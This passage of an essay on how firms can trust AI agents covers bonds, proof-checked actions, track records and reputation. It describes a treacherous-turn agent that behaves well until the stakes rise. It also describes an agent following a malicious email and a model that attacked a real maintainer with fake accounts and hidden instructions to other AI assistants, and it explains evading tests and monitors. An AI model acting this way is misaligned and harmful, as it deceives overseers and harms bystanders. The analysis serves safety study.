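*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard under which a council of agents answers questions. The agents commit to their answers before revealing them, and staking gives them an incentive to answer properly. Only 2 of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts. A stake in tokens can also lose value. If the token's price halves, a stake that was worth $2,000 gives the firm only $1,000 of protection.

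An insurer can take responsibility as a third party. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers AI errors. It pays out if a tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer needs a reliable test at the outset to know what performance to expect.

Insurance suits honest errors better than theft, since policies normally exclude the insured company's own fraud. Full cover also weakens an operator's reason to be careful. If the insurer would cover the whole $100,000 loss from an accident, the operator again values the monitoring at $50. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by making the operator pay the first part of any loss, raising premiums after a claim, or requiring the monitoring as a condition of cover.

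Legal liability would make operators pay after harm has occurred. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues for liability as one of three principles for governing agents, alongside inclusivity and visibility. But the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which treats software as a product, lets only natural persons claim compensation. The invoice firm would therefore have to rely on its contract or on national law.

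Ordinary compensation would also be too small to deter theft. An operator that diverts $500 and has a one in four chance of having to repay it comes out $375 ahead on average. Damages would have to be $2,000, four times the loss, and more if the firm sometimes failed to win or collect. A bond has to be just as large, but the money is already set aside.

### Checking every action before it runs

A firm could instead prevent the operator's agent from making a forbidden payment at all. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system that does this by requiring a mathematical proof with every action. Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. It works as follows:

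1. The family and the agency sign a formal contract. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate.
2. Before work starts, a program called the Airlock takes custody of the passport and a €300 escrow, which is the agency's payment. The agent runs in isolation and can act only through the tools that the contract lists.
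3. The agent proposes an action, such as booking a hotel, and supplies a proof that the action respects the contract.
4. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, then checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the action goes ahead. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.
5. When the agent proves that it has obtained the bookings and the visa, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

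The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. A rating model that both sides chose in advance then gives the hotel 5 out of 10, and asking again returns the same rating. The agent also follows an instruction in a malicious email and tries to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this too, because there is no valid proof for the action. It can stop both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the attack.

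The proof has to cover everything the agent can't see. Let v be the agent's view of the situation, C the contract's clauses and D the model of what a tool can do. For a proposed action i, the agent must prove that

for every state s with View(s) = v and C(s), and every state s′ with D(i, s, s′), C(s′) holds

In every situation consistent with what the agent sees, if the contract holds before a tool call, it must still hold afterwards, whatever the tool does. Suppose the agent has already committed €900. It can prove that a booking costing at most €850, including fees, stays within the budget, because the total is at most €1,750. It can't prove this for a €1,200 booking. The tool model must also allow at least one result, because otherwise an action outside the model would pass automatically.

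Circumstances can change while the agent prepares a proof. The Airlock therefore runs its own control steps between actions, and each proof must remain valid for a stated number of them. If the proof arrives too late, the agent has to start again from a newer view.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for any agent, even one trying to break them. The proof relies on assumptions about the rest of the system, such as a sound proof checker and accurate tool models, but not on assumptions about the agent's aims. It also doesn't rely on the prospect of future work, so the protection is the same on a one-off job as on the thousandth task.

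For the invoice firm, the clauses could require each payment to match an invoice, go to an approved account and not repeat an earlier payment. This would stop the operator from sending $500 to its own account. If the firm can't rule out diversions but can cap them at $100, the bond for a one-off invoice still falls from $2,000 to $400.

The Airlock could also have prevented the PocketOS deletion if a clause had protected the production data, since the agent could have reached that data only through the Airlock. This isolation is essential because an agent that can find a working access token elsewhere can bypass the proof checker.

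### What a formal contract leaves out

The parties can enforce only what they remember to write down. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. They suggest using other AI agents to look for such loopholes before anyone signs.

Some requirements also need judgment. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties have to appoint an expert, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict. A hotel could write its description to get a better rating from that model. The proof would then correctly show that the hotel had a rating of 7, even though the family would hate it.

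Records can also be wrong. The invoice firm could require a delivery record before each payment, but the proof checker couldn't detect a fake one. It also couldn't detect that the operator's director secretly owned an approved supplier. An unsuitable agent might misread an invoice and still produce a payment that satisfied every clause.

The clauses can't make an agent do good work, either. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, which is why the travel contract also has an escrow and a deadline. Even a willing agent may fail to find a proof in time, and no general procedure can settle every statement a contract might require. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open whether agents can find proofs and parties can write contracts at an acceptable cost.

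Bonds could cover some of these gaps. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could compare payments with bank statements and refund any discrepancy from reserved funds. They leave the design of deposits and insurance to future work.

### Objections to bonds

Many operators couldn't afford the larger bonds in these examples. A small company might be able to post $2,000 but not the $50,000 it would need if the firm examined its payments once every 100 invoices. The firm can reduce that to $5,300 by examining them every ten invoices, and it can reduce the bond further by limiting the size of payments. Alternatively, an insurer or another third party could put up the money. The operator must still expect to repay it or face higher charges after misconduct. Otherwise, it would have no more to lose than before.

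A dishonest firm might also seize the bond. Akerlof and Katz assume that employers never make false accusations, but the Cato Institute's *Mandatory Retirement Age Rules* notes that deferred pay becomes unworkable if employers dismiss workers early to avoid paying it. It favours rules against age discrimination partly for this reason, but an AI operator has no comparable protection.

The firm is most tempted to seize the bond without cause in short dealings, when the bond is largest. If 300 tasks remain, each worth $8 to the firm, it would give up $2,400 of future gains to seize a $500 bond. On a one-off job, it could seize a $2,000 bond and lose no future gains. A neutral party should therefore hold the money, or forfeited bonds should go to someone other than the firm, though the second option would leave the firm with no compensation from the bond.

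A neutral party will want evidence before it hands over the money. If it upholds only half of the firm's justified accusations, the operator's chance of losing the bond falls to one in eight, and a one-off job needs a $4,000 bond. The Airlock's log, which both sides can read but not alter, would make accusations easier to settle.

Honest errors raise a similar difficulty. If the neutral party wrongly takes a $2,000 bond once in every 1,000 tasks, the bond costs an honest operator an average of $2 a task. At one in 400, it costs $5, which is the operator's entire profit, so honest operators will refuse the work. The parties can make these mistakes rarer by tying the full penalty to a specific act, such as paying an account that the operator controls. The operator would pay only for the damage from an ordinary botched payment.

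Bonds have least effect on an agent whose aims don't depend on money. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The operator's bond can still pay for better supervision, but supervision helps only if the operator can recognise what the agent is doing. Enforced limits don't have this weakness, because the Airlock blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent wants. But an agent with harmful aims will look for ways to do harm that the clauses allow, so the firm should give it only tools whose worst permitted use the firm could tolerate.

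## Extending trust in steps: what a track record proves

Incremental trust means giving an agent narrow permissions at first and widening them in steps as it builds a good track record. The evidence comes from real work, so it costs less than a long test, and nobody has to put up a bond. But the record has to predict how the agent will behave with the wider permissions, and whether it does depends on the kind of fault the agent might have.

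### Faults that show and faults that wait

Bayes' rule turns a track record into a probability. In the invoice example one agent in ten is unsuitable, so the odds of having an unsuitable one start at 1 to 9. A suitable agent always produces a clean record. An unsuitable one fails on 5% of tasks, so it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. After n clean tasks, the odds are therefore

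(1/9) × 0.95ⁿ

After 50 clean tasks they are about 1 to 117, a 0.8% chance that the agent is unsuitable. After 100 the chance is 0.07%.

Now suppose that an unsuitable agent pays every small invoice correctly until the firm lets it handle large ones, and then diverts the money. Its record on small invoices is certain to be clean, just as a suitable agent's is. Each correct payment therefore multiplies the odds by 1, so the chance that the agent is unsuitable stays at 10% however long the record grows.

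| Clean tasks so far | Unsuitable agent fails on 5% of tasks | Fails on 1% of tasks | Behaves well until the stakes are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.0005% | 10% |

A track record is evidence only to the extent that good and bad agents would have produced different records. If bad agents fail a fifth as often, the firm needs about five times as many tasks to learn the same amount. If the firm notices only half of all botched payments, 100 tasks with no observed failure provide about as much evidence as 50 would if it noticed them all.

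A firm may face both kinds of fault. Suppose 9 agents in 100 make ordinary errors and 1 in 100 is waiting for a larger sum. If an agent completes a hundred tasks without error, it is almost certainly not one of the error-prone agents. But the chance that it is waiting rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because a clean record rules out nearly all the error-prone agents and none of those that are waiting.

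At that 1.1% chance of theft, letting the agent make a single $50,000 payment unchecked saves the firm $20 but carries an average loss of about $550. A $20 saving justifies risking at most $1,800 on one payment. If the firm expects to make 50 such payments and would notice the first theft at once, the limit rises to $90,000 per payment, because the savings recur and the theft happens only once. Expecting to use the agent for longer therefore helps to justify the risk, though a longer track record does not reduce it.

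Updates also weaken a record. As assumed earlier, an update has a 2% chance of making a suitable agent unsuitable. If the operator installs a new version after the firm has seen 100 clean tasks, the chance that the agent makes ordinary errors rises from 0.07% to about 2.1%. The firm needs another 68 clean tasks to bring that chance back down to 0.07%, which is nearly a quarter of the 300 tasks that each model handles in the three-month example.

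### Starting small

Long before AI agents became a concern, economists studied cheats who build trust first. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel considers someone who relies repeatedly on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has good reason to tell the truth for a while, because accurate reports make the other person rely on it more. It lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing its credibility.

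Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) study how two partners can set the stakes over time when each is unsure whether the other wants the partnership to last. Higher stakes make both cooperation and betrayal more rewarding. If the stakes start low enough and rise gradually, partners who want to cooperate can do so even if they began very pessimistic about each other. Opportunists tend to reveal themselves early, when they can do little damage. The 2002 paper assumes that the partners can commit to a schedule of stakes, while the 1999 paper examines which schedules survive if they can renegotiate.

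This works because opportunists are impatient, and it depends heavily on that impatience. Suppose a thief cares only about making one theft, and the relationship has a 99% chance of surviving each task. If the firm raises the payment limit by more than about 1% a task, the thief does better to wait, because the larger sum available at the next task outweighs the risk that the relationship ends first. To make the thief steal early, the firm must raise the limit more slowly. Going from $50 to $5,000 would then take at least about 460 tasks, and only about 1% of such relationships last that long.

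With a 99.9% chance of surviving each task, the same climb takes about 4,600 tasks. An agent that doesn't mind waiting and is sure it will survive won't reveal itself under any rising schedule. An operator that earns $5 a task while it waits is more patient than this thief.

Laboratory experiments suggest that starting small helps willing people build cooperation. In *Building Rational Cooperation on Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner and let them decide how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. The players learned to put less on the first round than on the second, and earned more by doing so. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a group game in which contributing pays only if everybody contributes. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some jumped from low stakes to high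 ones, and some moved up gradually. The gradual groups coordinated best once the stakes were high.

Neither experiment gives much reason to think that a track record will expose an agent that behaves well early in order to cheat later. In the group game nobody gains by letting the others down, so a good history only has to reassure people that everyone else will do their part. Players can gain by cheating in the two-round game, but the first round doesn't reveal who is behaving well only to cheat in the second. Starting small worked in that game because enough people were willing to cooperate if they expected the same in return, and we don't know how many AI agents have an equivalent disposition.

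### Checking less once trust is established

A firm can also reward a good record by checking less often. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a decision to stop spending effort on verifying what a partner did. An observer can then measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what either party thinks.

Their model extends one they had built for the prisoner's dilemma. Players meet repeatedly in games where cooperation earns each of them 1 point a round, and a player who checks what the partner did loses a fraction of a point. A player using tit-for-tat checks every round. A trusting player also starts with tit-for-tat, but keeps a count of the partner's cooperative moves minus its betrayals. Once the count passes a threshold, the trusting player checks only in randomly chosen rounds. If a check reveals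 a betrayal, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

Perret and colleagues use a game of 50 rounds in which each check deducts 0.25 points. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the player then checks one round in ten. Against a partner who always cooperates, this player makes 14 checks on average and earns 0.93 points a round, compared with 50 checks and 0.75 points a round for a player who always checks.

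The researchers also included a strategy built to exploit this, which cooperates until it reaches the threshold and then defects. If the other player checks one round in ten, the strategy gets away with about ten betrayals before it is caught. In the paper's games, a betrayal earns at most 2 points, so those ten earn at most 20, while cooperating through the remaining 40 rounds would have earned 40. Even this strategy is therefore a poor choice in a long relationship, provided the checks don't become too rare.

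Perret and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players, who tended to copy whoever earned more, to find out which strategies would spread. When checks were costly, trusting players often displaced tit-for-tat players, and their presence raised overall cooperation even when there were exploiters. This benefit was greatest when the temptation to defect was strong. Trust also helped in all the games when players made a moderate number of mistakes.

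The invoice firm can't apply this result directly, because a diversion earns the operator 100 times the honest profit ($500 against $5), while the ratio in the paper's games never exceeds 2. If the firm checks one payment in ten and a check always finds a diversion, the operator has reason to stay honest only if it expects at least 1,000 further tasks, up from 400 when the firm caught a quarter of diversions. Once a good run has ruled out a hidden fault, the firm can save money by checking less, but this weakens the deterrent against hidden action, which the run hasn't ruled out. The firm could keep the threshold for reducing checks secret, or vary it, so that an exploiter doesn't know when to start diverting payments.

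*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proposes an even more direct way to learn whom to trust. Its "delegation bandit" treats each task as a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. The principal either does the task or hands it to an agent, sees how well it went, and uses all the results so far to choose again. In the paper's preliminary simulations, the principal followed a standard rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which scores each option by its average result plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often. The bonus makes the principal try every option before settling on one. The principal's choices approached the best delegation policy across a range of set-ups.

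The paper explains that this is unsurprising, because each option in the simulations has a fixed average payout that the principal can discover. An agent that behaves well until the stakes rise has no such fixed average, and its early results would lead the rule to choose it more and more often. The paper also cautions that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, so it recommends working out the expected gains and losses beforehand for one-off or high-impact decisions. The invoice firm might accept a few $2,400 failures while it learns about the agent, but a single $500,000 failure would cost more than the agent could save in 25,000 tasks.

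### A payment limit that rises and then falls

The condition for an honest operator, g ≤ sV, can be turned round to give a limit on what the firm should let the operator handle. With a one-in-four chance of catching a diversion and a $5 profit per task, an operator that expects n further tasks stays honest if

g ≤ ¼ × $5 × n = $1.25n

When eighty more tasks are expected, the operator has reason to resist a temptation of up to $100. When forty are expected, the limit is $50. If the operator could divert an entire payment, these are also the largest payments it should make unchecked.

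If the contract has a known end, n falls by one with every task, and the limit should fall with it. The limit is zero on the last task, so a human has to release that payment or the operator has to post a bond. The falling limit also blocks backward induction, which needs a last task on which cheating is profitable. There is no such task if the gain from cheating always stays below the operator's remaining stake.

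Early in the contract a different limit may apply, because the firm hasn't yet learned much about the agent. Suppose an unsuitable agent botches 5% of payments, each botched payment loses its full value, and the firm will accept an average loss of $5 a payment from the risk that the agent is unsuitable. If that risk is 10%, the limit is $1,000, and it rises as a good record makes the risk smaller. The firm should apply whichever limit is lower. The table shows both over a contract of 2,400 invoices.

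| Clean tasks so far | Limit from the record | Limit from future work | Limit to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $2,990 | $1,600 |
| 23 | $3,030 | $2,970 | $2,970 |
| 1,200 | No practical limit | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 2,000 | No practical limit | $500 | $500 |
| 2,399 | No practical limit | $0 | $0 |

The limit nearly triples over the first 23 tasks and then declines over the other 2,377. A firm that kept raising it as the record lengthened would set it highest at the end, when the operator had least to lose. In an open-ended contract, the second limit stays level. If the relationship always has a 99% chance of continuing after each task, the operator always expects 99 more tasks, and the firm can leave the limit at about $124 indefinitely.

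This reasoning applies to an operator that weighs financial gains against financial losses. The second limit does not protect against an agent with its own aims, unless those aims also depend on keeping the work.

### Why early autonomy may fall short of the ideal

Tian derives a similar pattern in a different way. In Tian's model, the principal commits at the start to rules that determine how much control an agent gets at each date. Control can mean autonomy, computing power or access to tools. As in the model of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent can understate its abilities. The principal must therefore reward the agent for reporting truthfully, and economists call this reward an information rent.

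The principal can reduce the rent by giving less control to agents that report a low type, so that understating pays less. It therefore holds control below the level that would be efficient if it knew the agent's type. In a simple version of the model, the principal acts as if the agent's type at date t were

current type − (rent weight × persistence)

where persistence measures how much the agent's initial type still influences its type at date t. If each date carries over nine tenths of that influence, a gap that starts at 20 units shrinks to 7 after ten more dates. The principal can then afford to give the agent more control.

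The gap shrinks because what the agent knew about itself at the start becomes less relevant, not as a reward for good conduct. It would shrink in the same way if the principal had learned nothing from watching the agent work. If the agent's type never changed, persistence would stay at 1 and the gap would not shrink. The unsuitable invoice agent is such a case, because its faults last as long as its version does. Tian's argument gives the firm a reason to start with narrow permissions, but for faults that don't change, only the agent's record can give it a reason to widen them.

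Hidden action is a second limit on how much control the principal can give the agent. After reporting, the agent still chooses what to do, and the principal can offer only so much reward for doing it properly. The agent would misuse any control beyond what those incentives can support. For this reason, the principal may have to restrict even an agent with the highest initial type, which faces no gap from hidden information under the model's usual assumptions. The incentives can also strengthen or weaken over time, so the total gap between actual and efficient control need not shrink steadily, and autonomy need not rise steadily. The falling payment limit is an example. The model is purely theoretical, and its cleanest results assume that the agent's private information can be reduced to one number about its payoffs, which leaves out most of what a principal would want to know about an agent's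 aims.

### The agent that waits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the patient cheat in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected or shut down, and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. Applied to an agent earning its permissions step by step, the argument needs these premises:

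1. The agent has an aim that conflicts with the principal's, and the aim carries over from one task to the next.
2. It understands that good conduct now will bring wider permissions later.
3. It can tell when it has reached a real opportunity, as distinct from a test or a payment that someone will check.
4. Until then it can behave well without slipping, both in what it does and in any reasoning that the principal can read.
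5. It expects to gain more from the later opportunity than it gives up by waiting, and expects to be in service when the opportunity comes.

If all five hold, a misaligned agent and an aligned one produce the same record, and the principal is in the situation described in the last column of the first table.

An agent can follow a consistent policy without remembering earlier tasks. Many current agents start each task with no memory of the one before, and sceptics can point out that they may have no lasting aim to protect. But if every copy of a model has the same tendency, each could decide independently to behave well on a $50 payment and badly on a $50,000 one.

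A more practical response is to make it hard for the agent to judge when to misbehave, as the memory-wiping scheme of Chen and colleagues does. A firm could include large invoices in the agent's ordinary work and secretly block their payment. These test invoices have to look as tempting as real ones, though, and an agent capable enough to be trusted with large payments may also be good at noticing that a payment didn't go through.

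A waiting agent would also find it hard to behave perfectly for a long time. If such an agent slips on 1% of tasks, 500 clean tasks lower the probability that an agent is waiting from 10% to 0.07%. Less capable models should be worse at hiding their aims, so developers might see the tendency in an early model before it becomes dangerous in a later one. Bostrom anticipated this hope and thought it could mislead developers. They might see their systems behave better as they become more intelligent and conclude that intelligence makes AI safe, when a more intelligent system has simply understood sooner that it should cooperate. Training can make this worse if it removes only the misbehaviour that developers can see.

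A misaligned agent also needs a reason to wait for larger permissions. An invoice agent with a service life of three months has only 300 tasks in which to cheat. If the firm never raises the limit to a sum worth the risk of getting caught, the agent does honest work until the operator retires it, and the firm profits without ever learning that the agent was misaligned. This is perhaps the best reply for a principal, because it doesn't require anyone to detect anything. But the principal gives up whatever the larger permissions would have earned, and an agent that cares about what its successors can do might keep behaving honestly so that one of them can cheat later.

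The argument includes no estimate of how many agents would behave this way. A clean record on small tasks doesn't change that share, so an estimate has to come from other evidence, such as tests that deliberately give agents a chance to do harm.

### What a security incident showed about tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, obtained some of this evidence by accident. It was giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had left internet access on and disabled some safety filters to see everything the models could do. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

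Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

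*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access.

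With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

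An agent's answers about what it should do are weak evidence of what it will do during a hard task. A firm that questioned its invoice agent about fraud before raising the agent's payment limit would learn very little about how it would handle invoices.

The researchers then built 100 simulated challenges of a similar kind and ran eight models through each of them between two and five times.

| Developer | Model | Runs | Share in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
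|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had the only two perfect records, but they gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 completed 500 runs without attempting an attack, which by the 3/n rule puts its rate of attempts in these scenarios below about 0.6%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as having no way to carry out the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A principal who saw only the results would treat the two records alike, even though GPT-5.5 might attempt attacks if a change, such as a new tool,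 made them easier.

Opus 5.5's record is hard to interpret because it and the other recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. The researchers therefore can't say whether these models have better dispositions or are better at spotting tests. A patient cheat would create the same ambiguity, although nothing in the report indicates that Opus 5.5 is one.

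Even a few runs that the model took for ordinary work would be strong evidence. If Opus 5.5 attacked as readily as Mythos 5 whenever it wasn't suspicious, and it was unsuspicious in only 30 of its 300 runs, it would almost certainly have attacked in at least one of those 30. But such runs are hard to identify. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its written reasoning, yet when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model that doesn't mention a test in its reasoning may still have suspected one.

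A different suspicion, that nothing in the test is real, could make the results look too bad. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, which was real work. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes take them in real work.

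Mythos 5 attacked a bystander to get a trivial prize after it ran out of legitimate ways to get it. This doesn't look like a treacherous turn, in which the model would have built up trust and waited for a valuable target. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably driven to finish the task, which led it to accept bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers have one. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning, together with recklessness in pursuit of a task, in separate incidents during its own tests. The evidence all comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour.

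This motive requires no aim beyond the current task, which weakens the first premise of Bostrom's argument but doesn't make the track record better evidence. An agent that behaves recklessly only when every permitted route is blocked will have a spotless record on work where those routes are open, so the firm's calculation is the same as if the agent had been biding its time. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made the action look justified.

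A reckless agent, unlike a patient cheat, isn't trying to look good, so a principal can expose it by choosing the right tasks. Before the invoice firm raises a limit, it could give the agent some invoices it has no permitted way to pay, for instance because the credentials have expired, and see whether it stops and asks or looks for a way round. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential problem of that sort. The firm would learn more about this fault from ten blocked tasks handled properly than from a thousand routine payments.

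## Reputation systems: learning from other people's dealings with an agent

A firm with only one invoice to process can't build its own record of an agent's work, and the agent's operator has no future work from that firm to lose. A reputation system, a shared record of how past customers fared, can help with both problems. If a hundred one-off customers each report that the agent handled their payment properly, the next customer has the same evidence as a firm that has used the agent a hundred times. An operator that steals from one customer can also lose the business of everyone who reads about the theft.

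Suppose new customers keep arriving with ten invoices each, and the operator always expects 500 further tasks in total. Ten tasks are far too few to keep it honest, but 500 are more than the 400 it needs, provided that every later customer would refuse to hire a known thief. The condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ s × r × V

where V now covers work from every customer, and r is the share of that work the operator would lose after one customer caught it. If only half of later customers read the record and act on it, the operator must expect 800 further tasks instead of 400.

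### How reputations form and why they fade

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that a little doubt about the other side's type can restore honesty even when both sides know which task is last, a case where backward induction seemed to rule it out. They studied a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, so competitors who are sure of its motives will always enter. But if there is a small chance the store is a type that always fights, an ordinary store gains by fighting early, because competitors may then take it for that type and stay out of the other towns.

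The same reasoning applies to the invoice operator. Suppose 1 operator in 100 would never steal, the rest would steal whenever it was profitable, and every theft becomes public at once. A customer gains $20 from an honest payment and loses $480 from a theft, so trusting an operator with an invoice is worthwhile only if the chance of honesty is at least 96%. On the last invoice, only the operators that would never steal are honest, so the customer must be at least 96% sure that it has one of these.

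On the invoice before that, an ordinary operator has a reason to be honest some of the time, since the last customer won't hire a known thief. If p is the chance that the operator is incorruptible, and ordinary operators are honest just often enough for a clean payment to raise p to 96%, the total chance of an honest payment is p/0.96. The customer therefore hires the operator if p is at least 0.96², or 92%. With n invoices left, the requirement is

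p ≥ 0.96ⁿ

This falls to about 1% when 113 invoices remain. Until then ordinary operators stay honest, and after that they steal with increasing probability. The length of this risky period doesn't depend on the length of the contract, so in a contract of 2,400 invoices the first 2,287 are safe. If 1 operator in 10 is incorruptible, the risky period shrinks to the last 57 invoices.

That result relies on customers seeing every theft. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) examined the case where customers see only imperfect signs of theft. Suppose customers notice a bad result on 1% of honest payments and 25% of thefts. If they are 99.9% sure that an operator is incorruptible, one bad result lowers that to about 97.6%, which is still enough for them to hire it. The operator can therefore steal occasionally without losing work. But an operator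 that steals on one task in ten produces bad results 3.4% of the time instead of 1%, and customers eventually work out that it steals.

Cripps and colleagues proved that a reputation of this kind, where good behaviour depends on customers' doubt about the operator's type, can't last forever. An operator with enough future work at stake can still find honesty worthwhile after that doubt has gone. A reputation can also last longer if something keeps renewing the doubt, such as a change of owner, because the operator then has to prove itself again.

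### Cheap new names

An operator with a bad reputation may change its name. Feldman and Chuang call this whitewashing in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) had already worked out how it harms everyone else. In their model, randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma, and newcomers replace some of them after each round. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names freely.

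If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing only those who had cheated. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return under a new one. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating after a single betrayal, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than making all newcomers, including honest ones, accept bad treatment at first because any of them could be a returning cheat.

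In the invoice example, an operator that can whitewash loses only the cost of starting again, rather than V, when a customer catches it stealing. That cost must be at least $2,000 to deter a theft. If customers impose it by paying newcomers only enough to cover their costs, a newcomer must complete 400 tasks before it earns the usual $5 profit per task. A model that serves one client for 300 tasks would never reach that point, so either the name has to stay in use after the model is replaced or the model needs more customers.

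An entry fee for each name would let customers trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person a single name in each community, which they can't replace, without revealing who they are. Certifying AI agents this way would achieve little, since anyone can make another copy of an agent. The certificate would have to belong to the person or company responsible for the agent, and a company that can set up subsidiaries cheaply might still obtain several.

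### The value of a good name on eBay

The value of a good reputation is hard to measure because sellers with better reputations may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. Observational studies of the auction site eBay had produced conflicting results on how much ratings mattered. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised field experiment that separated the effect of reputation from these other differences. An established postcard dealer prepared matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a new name with no history. Shipping, billing and payment were the same for both.

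Buyers were willing to pay more when the seller used the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new names with and without one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers already distrusted new sellers so much that a bad rating added little, or perhaps they didn't look at the ratings.

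The experiment involved one dealer selling inexpensive goods, and it measured how buyers responded to a reputation, not whether the reputation made the seller more honest. If the premium were similar for AI agents, a good reputation would offer limited protection. Suppose the invoice operator charges $10 a task and would have to charge 8.1% less under a new name. It would lose 81 cents a task, so it would take about 2,500 tasks at the lower price to lose $2,000. In practice the operator would lose less per task over time, because the discount would shrink as the new name gained ratings.

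eBay lets people rate each other only after completing a transaction. About half of buyers did so, according to earlier research by Resnick and Zeckhauser, and only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative. If customers with complaints are less likely to report them, a shared record will make operators look better than they are.

### What carries the name when the agent is software

A human seller's reputation usually belongs to one unchanging person, but an AI agent has several parts that can change separately, so a record of its past dealings has to specify which parts it describes.

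| What the record names | What a good record is evidence of | What makes it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Error rates and tendencies that all copies share | Different tools or instructions |
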